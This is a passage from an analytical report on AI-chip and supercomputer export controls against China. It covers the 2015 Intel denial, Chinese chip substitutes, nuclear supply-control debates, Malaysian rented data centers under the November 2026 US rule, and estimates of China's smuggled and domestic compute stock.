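The refusal came before the public announcement. According to Intel's statement, which WikiChip reproduces, the US Commerce Department told the company in August 2014 that it needed a license for these sales, then denied one. China Economic Review's *US agencies block exports to Chinese supercomputer projects* dates the denial to late autumn. In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) added NUDT and three national supercomputing centers to a list of foreign organizations to which exporters may not ship without a license. The US government believed that the centers' Tianhe machines were used for nuclear weapons work. The rule covered every item under American export law, but license applications for the four Chinese institutions were to be reviewed case by case, while those for seven Pakistani and Emirati parties in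 the same notice faced a presumption of denial.

NUDT designed its own replacement, the Matrix-2000. The computer scientist Jack Dongarra, an editor of the TOP500, estimated that designing the chip and its software took about two years, HPCwire (2017) reported. He judged the chip roughly equal to the Intel part that Washington had refused. NUDT was already planning the chip before the ban, but the work still ran late. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, appeared on the June 2018 list at 61.4 petaflops, according to TOP500 (2018), two years later than originally planned.

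The Matrix-2000 performed about 2.5 trillion 64-bit operations a second. NUDT had therefore caught up with the product it could not buy, but in 2018 American laboratories were installing Nvidia's V100, which was about three times as fast, at 7 to 8 trillion.

Even then, Tianhe-2A was only partly Chinese. Each of its 17,792 nodes still contained two older Intel processors, which NUDT paired with the new accelerators. The designers told Dongarra that a Chinese factory had made the Matrix-2000, but asked him not to disclose the manufacturing process.

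### What was domestic about TaihuLight

In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with 93 petaflops, nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2. A different organization built it, the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology, which was not on the 2015 list, although commentators often cite the machine as proof that the American refusal backfired. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, thought the embargo probably had no effect on TaihuLight's timetable, because the designers had already chosen a Chinese processor. That processor, the SW26010, belonged to a family whose first chip dated from 2006, and an earlier member had powered a supercomputer in 2011. The ban came only 16 months before TaihuLight appeared, while the Matrix-2000 took about two years even with planning already under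 way.

The refusal may still have sped up China's later chip development. Dongarra told SC16 (2016), the blog of an annual supercomputing conference, that after the block China invested heavily in research and replaced Intel's parts with its own designs. Feldman also says the embargo led to a more concerted effort to make such chips in China. Neither gives spending figures, so it is hard to say how much China would have invested anyway.

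The design of the SW26010 was the most clearly Chinese part of the machine. The chip had 260 cores and performed about 3 trillion operations a second, about as fast as the Intel chip planned for Tianhe-2. Feldman reported speculation that the design derived from Alpha, an American processor line of the 1990s, but The Next Platform's *A Look Inside China's Chart-Topping New Supercomputer* reports that Dongarra questioned the center and concluded that the chip was not an Alpha variant.

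The manufacturing was only partly Chinese. The builders did not reveal the process in 2016, but The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* later attributed the chip to SMIC and to a 28-nanometer process, several years behind the best available. SMIC's production lines used lithography machines and other tools from Europe, Japan and the United States, which it could still buy at the time.

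Sources disagree about the origin of the network connecting the 40,960 processors. The center called it a custom design, and Feldman accepted that. Dongarra thought that it looked like InfiniBand, a standard for fast links between computers, and perhaps came from Mellanox, an Israeli-American company. On the day of the ranking, Mellanox announced that its technology connected the machine, according to insideHPC's *Mellanox Technology Accelerates the World’s Fastest Supercomputer* (2016). Mellanox had a commercial reason to boast, but it would have been odd to invent a customer. Most likely, Chinese engineers built their own system around Mellanox chips.

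TaihuLight's main weakness was its memory. It used DDR3, an older and slower type, at a time when China had no large maker of such chips. On a second test, HPCG, which requires a computer to move a lot of data, TaihuLight reached only 0.3% of its peak speed, compared with 1.1% for Tianhe-2 and 1.2% for Titan, an older American machine. It still ran real scientific programs, two of which sustained 30 to 40 petaflops, and Dongarra rejected the suggestion that it was a stunt.

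The 2015 refusal was therefore narrow. It kept finished American processors from four institutions but left China free to buy the factory equipment, network chips and memory its engineers needed. The episode shows how quickly China could design around a missing chip, but it is weak evidence of what China can do without chipmaking machines, which Washington and its allies have withheld much more broadly since 2022.

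### Later Chinese supercomputers

The TaihuLight group later built OceanLight, an exascale computer, which can perform a billion billion operations a second. The Next Platform reported that China had already had OceanLight in the field for a year when the United States could not yet claim an exascale computer. OceanLight's processor, made with SMIC's 14-nanometer process, was about 4.6 times as fast as its predecessor, and the configuration that researchers tested used over 107,000 of these chips. The builders compensated for the older process by using more chips and more electricity.

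In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) listed seven more Chinese supercomputing organizations, this time with a presumption of denial. One was the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen. In June 2026 its LineShine computer took first place on the TOP500 list with 2,198 petaflops, the first Chinese system to lead since 2017 (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026), and it was still first in November (TOP500, 2026). Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, dates the start of hardware development to 2023 and describes a custom Chinese processor with HBM in the same package. The center did not state who made the processor or by what process, and Dongarra does not name the source of the HBM, which matters because most of the world's supply comes from outside China.

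An agreement on AI would need a different measure from Linpack, which uses 64-bit numbers, because AI training mostly uses 16-bit or shorter ones. By Dongarra's figures, LineShine's theoretical peak is about 11 exaflops (11,000 petaflops) on 16-bit numbers, equal to about 11,000 H100s. Counted in 8-bit operations, as Epoch AI does, it equals about 20,000. Either way, the world's top-ranked supercomputer is too small for the haven's run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which needs about 37,000 H100s. LineShine's 42 megawatts, however, would be about enough to power the haven's data center.

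Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) quotes Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, who argues that LineShine would miss the top five if the large American cloud companies entered their machines. He suspects that China wants the ranking to make export controls look useless. LineShine shows that a listed institution could obtain a very fast machine within about three years. But by Epoch AI's figures, it adds only about 1% to China's existing computing power.

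### Do supply controls stop nuclear weapons?

Scholars disagree about how much nuclear supplier controls achieve. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could build the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export rules can restrict. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British government studies.

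Uranium enrichment used to be a giant industrial undertaking. The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp, who describes early enrichment as using nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and Kemp thought that in 2014 it might cost as little as $20 million.

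Kemp found that today's controls would not have stopped past centrifuge programs, according to MIT News. He therefore calls it "misguided" to believe that most countries can build a bomb only if they can import the equipment, Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports. He wants governments to concentrate on why states want weapons. Some proposed AI agreements also address states' motives, by offering security guarantees and trade benefits.

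The opposing camp argues from the historical record. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig used new data on transfers of sensitive nuclear technology (weapon designs, bomb material, or the plants that produce it) and found that they are an important determinant of which states acquire weapons. France gave Israel such help from 1959 to 1965, and Kroenig (2010), in *Exporting the Bomb*, notes that most observers believe Israel had built its first weapon by 1967. At a discussion that Carnegie (2010) summarized, Kroenig and David Albright, who has studied the Khan network, said that proliferators usually get help from other states, companies and smugglers.

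Matthew Fuhrmann finds that even ordinary civilian nuclear cooperation raises the odds that a country will start a weapons program, especially if it faces a serious military threat. Nicholas Miller disputes this in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He accepts that a civilian program adds technical ability, but argues that it also makes a secret weapons program easier to detect and sanctions more painful, since the country relies on foreign fuel and equipment. If Miller is right, supplying a state under conditions can restrain it better than refusing to supply it. An AI agreement could use the same leverage with chips, as long as the buyer keeps needing new ones.

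Kemp and Kroenig disagree partly because they ask different questions. Kemp asks whether a state could enrich uranium without help, while Kroenig asks whether states that received help have acquired weapons more often. Both can be right if help saves years but isn't necessary. Kroenig's findings allow for this, because he treats a country's domestic capacity as an alternative to foreign assistance.

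Each side also has a weakness. Suppliers often help friends who have dangerous enemies. France helped Israel because the two had common enemies, and those enemies gave Israel a strong reason to want a bomb with or without French help. Some of the link Kroenig finds between nuclear assistance and proliferation may therefore reflect the recipients' motives rather than the assistance. Kemp mostly shows what states could do. No state has yet built its first weapon with centrifuges it developed alone. Pakistan, the only country whose first bomb came from centrifuges, started with stolen designs and foreign parts.

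### From centrifuges to AI chips

Kemp's argument depends on the simplicity of an old machine, and AI chips are among the hardest things to manufacture. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its planning figure for one bomb made from highly enriched uranium. The amounts of equipment, money and electricity for a training run depend on its size:

| | Uranium for one bomb a year | Training run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
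|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $20 million for the plant | About $12 million for 370 H100s | About $1.8 billion, with buildings and power |
| Electricity | One diesel generator | About half a megawatt | 40 to 60 megawatts |
| Who can make the equipment | Nearly all states, in Kemp's view | A few companies with foreign suppliers | A few companies with foreign suppliers |

For a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, denying chips is much more likely to work than denying centrifuges was. Khan's agents could split an order for parts among many ordinary workshops, but a chip buyer has to get tens of thousands of finished chips from very few sellers. The data center is also harder to hide than a building the size of a cafeteria. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, most of that advantage disappears. The chips cost less than Kemp's plant, and one large generator could run them. The haven still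 cannot make the chips, but it would need only a single shipment, and smugglers in both nuclear cases got far more than one through.

Another difference is that a state needs to evade nuclear controls only once, because highly enriched uranium stays usable for decades and a bomb of 1960s design still works. A state that wants to stay at the frontier of AI has to evade chip controls repeatedly, because its chips fall behind within a few years. The closer precedent is Soviet computing, where smuggling and copying gave engineers a usable machine every few years, always a generation or so late.

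The nuclear precedent fits better if the agreement aims to keep a holdout below a fixed level of capability. Better training methods reduce the computing power needed to reach that level each year, much as the centrifuge made enriched uranium cheaper. The reduction has been faster than in enrichment, where plants took about twenty years to shrink from the size of an industrial complex to that of a cafeteria. The owner of a trained model can keep it indefinitely, like a stock of bomb material, and can copy it for almost nothing, but the number of chips still limits how many copies can run at once. Denying chips could therefore still limit a holdout that had already trained a dangerous model, whereas withholding centrifuge parts from Pakistan after 1998 could not undo the bombs it already had.

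For a major power, the closest counterpart to the centrifuge is chip-making equipment. China can design processors, as the Matrix-2000 and SW26010 show, and it can build more factories without anyone's permission. Its weak point is the machines inside them, above all ASML's EUV lithography machines. Enrichment became easy for weaker states because a simpler method replaced the old one. If someone finds a comparably simple way to print advanced chips, controls on EUV machines will lose most of their force. If Barnett is right that new chipmaking processes take decades to mature, this is unlikely to happen soon, though China has more engineers and money to spend on the search than Pakistan or the Soviet Union ever had.

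## Malaysia, rented chips and the US rule of November 2026

Malaysia has no factory for advanced AI chips and, like the haven in the earlier example, has to buy them abroad. Until November 2026, most buyers there could do so without an American license. Many of the chips went into data centers that serve Chinese companies, which could not legally buy the same chips for use at home. The US government wanted to stop a major power from using a small state to get chips it could not buy directly. It did not object to Malaysia's own AI plans.

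### The data centers in Johor

Most of the new building is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which summarizes a Deutsche Welle report, attributes this to cheap electricity and good submarine cable connections. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that Malaysia has 117 data centers, and that data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2%, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), of the investment the government approved in the first nine months of 2026. Analysts think 30% to 45% of the country's data center capacity depends on Chinese demand, according to The Business Times' *Maybank reviews portfolio as chip curbs hit data centres*, though little public data supports this range. Chinese cloud companies were also expanding in Thailand and Indonesia, according to Caixin's *China Tech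 Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026).

In such a data center, one company owns the building, another may own the chips, and the tenant owns neither. Banks lend against the rental contracts and sometimes against the chips. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rents from DayOne and Bridge Data Centres, two of the region's largest borrowers, and Alibaba rented from a Singapore company called Megaspeed, according to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*. The tenant's engineers send programs and data to Johor over a network, the chips there do the computation, and the finished model comes back the same way. Engineers can also carry data and models by hand. The Wall Street Journal, as cited in Fortune (2025), reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of training data and planned to take the resulting models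 home.

The chips never enter China, and their owner on paper is a Singaporean or Malaysian company. A control on who may buy or receive chips therefore does not cover the company that uses them.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad supplied about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026. They supplied a larger share, about a third, of the computing power suited to training the most advanced models, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. That third is roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about 32 times what the haven needed for its training run.

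The Institute for Progress reached a similar figure in October. It expected remote access to provide about 24% of China's computing power by the end of 2026, three-quarters of it in Southeast Asia, and 31% by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the study, puts the amounts at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2027. The ChinaTalk and Institute for Progress estimates both depend on guesses about who the tenants are. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, and in April it used an older model to estimate the rented share at more than a third.

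Much less is known about chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks such rentals probably happen too, but that Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily on US soil.

### How many chips go on to China

Rented chips stay in Malaysia, while smuggled chips go to China, usually after an intermediary buys them by misstating the final user. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that a server rack with 72 restricted Nvidia chips, found in a Shanghai data center, was one it had legally shipped to a Malaysian customer a year earlier.

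One rack is little evidence of the total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the source of the median of 660,000 H100-equivalents used earlier, estimates it in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounted this sum, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and then scaled it up for undiscovered cases. With a median detection rate of 25%, each chip in the discounted sum counts as four.

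The second method starts with the black market inside China, where reporters have counted sellers and asked about their orders. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the chips each might handle in a year, anywhere from about 200 to 12,000, and added a margin for buyers who arrange their own imports. It then averaged the results of the two methods, giving more weight to the first.

| Estimate of chips smuggled into China through 2025 | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
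|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from known diversions | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from the resale market | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

The detection rate is the weakest input. Epoch AI based its estimate on tax evasion, where investigators catch about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they catch about 33%, and allowed a range of 10% to 80%. Two of the known cases also account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in servers, but explicitly trace only $510 million of that to China. In the other, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, Nvidia's inspection found about 86,000, and Epoch AI counted the difference of 50,000 as possibly diverted. An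 innocent explanation for the missing chips would remove a large part of the evidence.

The agreement between the estimates is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because they are not independent. ChinaTalk built its figure on an estimate for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security, and Epoch AI used the same work for its resale estimate. Epoch AI probably also counted some chips under both of its methods.

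Newer allegations would raise the total. The Information reported that a network linked to Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips into China, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, which adds that Reuters could not verify the claim. If it is true, this network could account for more than a third of Epoch AI's median estimate, although some of the shipments may be more recent than the period the estimate covers.

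In September 2026, Epoch AI published evidence from customs records. The exporting and importing countries both record a shipment, so their figures should be close. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap well. Restricted chips are legal to sell inside China, so a Chinese importer has little reason to hide them, while the exporter in Malaysia has a strong reason to declare them as something else.

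Trade records also differ for innocent reasons. An importing country often records where goods were made, while an exporting country records where they are going next, so a Malaysian server that reaches China through Hong Kong or Singapore can appear in one country's records of the trade but not the other's. Customs categories for servers also cover ordinary machines without AI chips. If the whole gap consisted of AI servers, it would amount to roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in Epoch AI's two largest cases, and fewer if importers declared the higher black market prices. That range is compatible with the 660,000 figure, since Malaysia is only one route, but can't confirm it.

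### What the rule requires

BIS, the Commerce Department's export office, put its rule into force on November 19, 2026, as an interim final rule, which applies while the public is still commenting on it. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, which would be enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. The rule binds any supplier who knows that a data center exceeds this threshold, wherever the data center is.

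The rule uses the same parent-company test as direct sales, and applies it to Macau and to countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. It also covers non-Chinese customers that train or supply models for Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS adds up the chips in linked data centers, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips among several buildings. If a data center's operator will not identify its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation.

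The rule also applies to chips that have already arrived. If an operator starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a license, even if the operator had no part in the original import. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license. BIS later gave the deadline as February 17, 2027, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

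Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a license whatever their use, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. For everyone else, BIS will consider the quality of the country's export controls and its cooperation with American enforcement (The National Law Review, 2026). A government that displeases Washington therefore puts every local company's application at risk. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA.

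A third part of the rule affects China more directly. Factories and packaging firms used to be able to certify for themselves that an advanced chip they made for a Chinese designer was not a restricted data center chip. BIS has narrowed that option, and the Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to ChinaTalk.

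The November rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the rationing plan that CSIS had criticized. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), that plan mainly consisted of a worldwide license requirement, favorable treatment for 18 countries in a top tier, limits on how many chips some other countries could receive, and a new control on the weights of advanced models. Companies were to comply from May 15, 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Diffusion Rule limited how much computing power a country could build up, whoever used it, while the November rule lets Malaysia build as much as it likes for American companies but subjects other users to close scrutiny. The old limit on small orders exempt from licensing was more than twice as high as the new one,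 according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### A disputed legal basis

American export law covers goods, software and technology. For years BIS advised that selling computing time fell outside the rules because the seller ships none of these to the customer. BIS supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have let it control such services. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives has passed legislation to extend the controls to remote access. That legislation has not become law.

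BIS now maintains that renting was already illegal. A rule of October 2023 barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS reads those words to include chips that a company in Malaysia uses on a Chinese client's behalf. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this reading, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about earlier deployments "contestable". BIS's own guidance of May 31, 2026 does not help its case. It told genuine data center operators who otherwise followed the rules that they need not stop using their chips, as Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026) describes. The guidance gave little sign that, on BIS's reading, a large part of the Johor industry had been breaking the law since 2023.

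The requirement that operators get a license for services on chips they already own looks the most vulnerable to a lawsuit. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which existing prohibition those licenses would lift. But the threat behind the requirement is "future export restrictions", and nobody disputes that BIS can refuse to let chips leave the United States. A Malaysian operator that won in court could still be unable to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips.

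### The first weeks

Lenders reacted before the first license decision. Data center companies in the Asia-Pacific region had borrowed about $49 billion since 2023, according to Bloomberg figures in The Business Times, often based on contracts with Chinese customers. Several bankers reviewing similar new deals withdrew from them or put them on hold. One lender sought legal advice about a $255 million loan for chips in Japan that the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu was going to use. Japan is not among the five countries, but the worldwide control on renting applies there. Citigroup and Standard Chartered asked their clients who was using the chips. Banks have begun doing some of the checks that BIS has too few officials to do in Johor.

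Companies that sell and rent out chips also pulled back. Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November, after American officials raised concerns. Nvidia had told data center operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. After the rule appeared, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

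So far, there are only forecasts of the effect on Chinese companies' budgets. *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) quotes the economist Haishi Li, who expects higher costs for AI developers and slower innovation, but a captive market for Chinese chipmakers. Reuters reported that the developer Zhipu's next flagship model could slip into 2027, and that another developer, Moonshot, might go from a major release every six months to more than a year between releases if it lost all its computing power abroad. Lin's article, which relays both claims, gives a second reason for delays, because American companies have begun to stop Chinese developers from training on the output of American models.

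ByteDance and Alibaba applied to send 1.12 million H200s to their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a House disclosure that ChinaTalk cites. BIS returned the applications without action. Approval would have roughly doubled the computing power China uses abroad.

### Why Malaysia complied

Malaysia gave in almost at once. On November 25, six days after the rule took effect, its second finance minister said "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. By the end of the month the government had taken the unusual step of directing local operators of advanced chips to follow the American rule. It had also told them not to host or serve Megaspeed and six related companies that Washington had blacklisted. The trade minister wanted Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers, and had said that data centers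 would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

Malaysia had little to lose economically by complying. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, calculated that even a six-month disruption, with a quarter of construction postponed, would take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027. Large Western cloud companies, which the finance minister described as dominant in Malaysia, do not need the new license if they are headquartered in the United States. Refusing to comply would have put that business at risk as well. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit compared with China's 38 billion. Malaysia also could not easily switch to Chinese chips, because Chinese chipmakers cannot yet meet demand at home.

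Washington also has some influence over foreign data centers through their operators, since American law can apply to an American operator even where it doesn't bind the host government. Weijers, Veld and Baker examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that, by their first estimate, American companies operate 48% of them by investment value.

Formal compliance does not stop smuggling, though. In March 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025), and that July Malaysia began requiring permits to move American AI chips in or out. Customs officers have since used the permit rule to seize 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026 and another 30 in October, and linked both seizures to a group behind five smuggling attempts, AP's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating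 export controls* (2026) reports. According to The Rakyat Post, the government admits that it has no specific law against physical re-export, which suggests that the permit rule has gaps. Singapore takes a more independent position and says it does not enforce American controls that other countries have not agreed to, although its police have charged people with lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment.

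Small states have done better when they resisted together and had industry on their side. The Diffusion Rule would have limited chips for much of the world, but the US dropped it before it applied, amid protests from chip companies and American allies. In 2026 Malaysia faced a narrower rule that spared the American companies with the most money to lose. The designers of an agreement could likewise expect weaker resistance if they refused chips to one haven than if they rationed them to a hundred countries.

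The US government's own hesitation did more to keep the rental route open than anything Malaysia did. Carnegie Endowment pointed out in May 2026 that BIS could already attach rental conditions to its chip export licenses but had not done so. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed BIS to issue it, a sign that the government was divided. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly. License reviews are case by case, with no published criteria for the data centers, and the rule exempts chips used only to recommend products or content to users. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites with likely Chinese tenants, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes to be ByteDance, whose main product is a recommendation system. A generous reading of the exemption could therefore leave much of the computing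 power in place.

A supplier that does enforce such a rule can police rented chips more easily than smuggled ones. About 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants is at three places in Johor. The addresses are known, and the owner can cut off a tenant at any time. A chip smuggled into China is beyond the supplier's control for as long as it works. Closing the rental market could therefore make matters worse in one respect, because companies that used to rent legally now have more reason to buy on the black market.

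In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's frontier computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping about half of it would produce the six-month delay in the article's title, and stopping all of it would produce a delay of about a year if the same relationship held. Malaysia's full cooperation could delay China by only about that long, because two-thirds of the computing power that China can use for frontier training is not rented.

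## How much computing power China makes and holds

Malaysian data centers supply only part of the computing power that Chinese developers use. Most of China's AI chips are inside the country, where no foreign data center owner can switch them off, and Chinese companies design a growing number of them. To restrain China, supplier states have to limit both the chips it buys and the chips it makes.

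### Four years of controls

The first American rules, in October 2022, barred selling China chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 design, or machines for advanced chip factories. The chip rules set thresholds for arithmetic speed and for the speed of links between chips. Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed roughly the same, slowed the links, and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. When Washington restricted those too, Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory.

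| Date | What changed | What Chinese companies could still buy legally |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts the A100, the H100 and advanced chipmaking machines | A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Washington restricts the A800 and H800 | H20 |
| December 2024 | Washington restricts HBM sold separately from a processor | H20, which comes with its own HBM |
| April 2025 | Washington restricts the H20 | Almost nothing from Nvidia |
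| Later in 2025 | Washington allows the H20 again, but Beijing discourages purchases | H20, in principle |
| January 2026 | Washington considers H200 sales case by case | H200, for approved companies |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the H200, and Washington restricts chips rented abroad | H200, if Nvidia resumes shipments |

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have legally bought foreign chips equal in computing power to about 460,000 H100s. It attributes about 86% of that computing power to Nvidia's A800, H800 and H20 and AMD's counterpart to the H20, all sold after the controls began. For their first two and a half years, the controls mostly steered Chinese buyers toward weaker chips.

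Controls on machines have had fewer reversals. The Dutch ban on EUV sales has held throughout, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands restricted some of the older DUV equipment as well. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describe two gaps. Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American rules six months late or not at all, and Chinese companies used the delay to order years' worth of equipment. ASML could also still sell them the NXT:1980, a DUV machine good enough for 7-nanometer chips, the generation of the A100. (Smaller numbers mean newer processes with denser circuits.)

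Advance notice weakened the controls on memory just as much. Washington announced its HBM restrictions on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks that month. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks, so those shipments were enough for about 875,000 chips, more than Huawei made in all of 2025. Public negotiations over an agreement would give a holdout far longer to stockpile.

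### The H200 sales

The H200 is the most powerful AI chip that Washington has approved for China. President Trump announced the sales in December 2025, and the rule followed in January. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, the rule limited shipments to half the quantity Nvidia sold to American customers and required independent testing in the United States. The chips also faced a 25% tariff when they entered the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

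McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but far fewer chips arrived, largely because Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

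On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200-family chips to China, without explaining why. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter ending October 25, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. That is about 77,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the H100 price in MIRI's draft treaty. The 600,000 chips reported to be in Hong Kong would be worth nearly $19 billion at the same price, so either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales or the reported number is too high.

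If the number is right, Beijing kept its own developers from using chips equal to 600,000 H100s, about two-thirds of the computing power Huawei will make in 2026. Each H200 in Hong Kong counts as one H100 because the two chips have the same arithmetic speed.

### Reconciling the estimates of China's stock

Epoch AI puts China's ownership share at 5%, or about one million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's April 2026 count is 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of the difference comes from which chips each one includes. Epoch AI counts Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought legally, while ChinaTalk tries to count every chip that a Chinese company can use.

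| ChinaTalk's estimate | H100-equivalents | Included in Epoch AI's 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | Yes |
| Huawei chips | 701,000 | Yes |
| Chips from other Chinese designers | 204,000 | No |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | No |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | No |
| Total | 2.84 million | |

The first two rows add up to 1.16 million, close to Epoch AI's figure. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk took most of its Nvidia and Huawei numbers from Epoch AI. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the world's stock. That is the best estimate of the computing power that was physically in China at the start of 2026 and that suppliers cannot take back.

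Two other sources offer a rough check. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese official's speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics on AI computing usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. A second ChinaTalk article, working from demand, estimated that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock. It estimated that those uses need about 431,000 once idle time is included, and that training needs another 128,000.

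The demand estimate implies that about 560,000 chips are in use. The author reaches a total of 2.8 million by assuming that only 20% of all the chips China has ever bought are working at any moment, with the rest in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The demand estimate therefore supports a minimum of about half a million much better than it supports the total.

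H100-equivalents are also a poor measure of the chips that China has most of. The H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running finished models, which depends heavily on memory. The Ascend 910C counts as 0.77 of an H100 based on its rated speed, but McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers got about 60% of an H100's performance from it. At that rate, the 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count would be worth about 390,000 H100s instead of 499,000.

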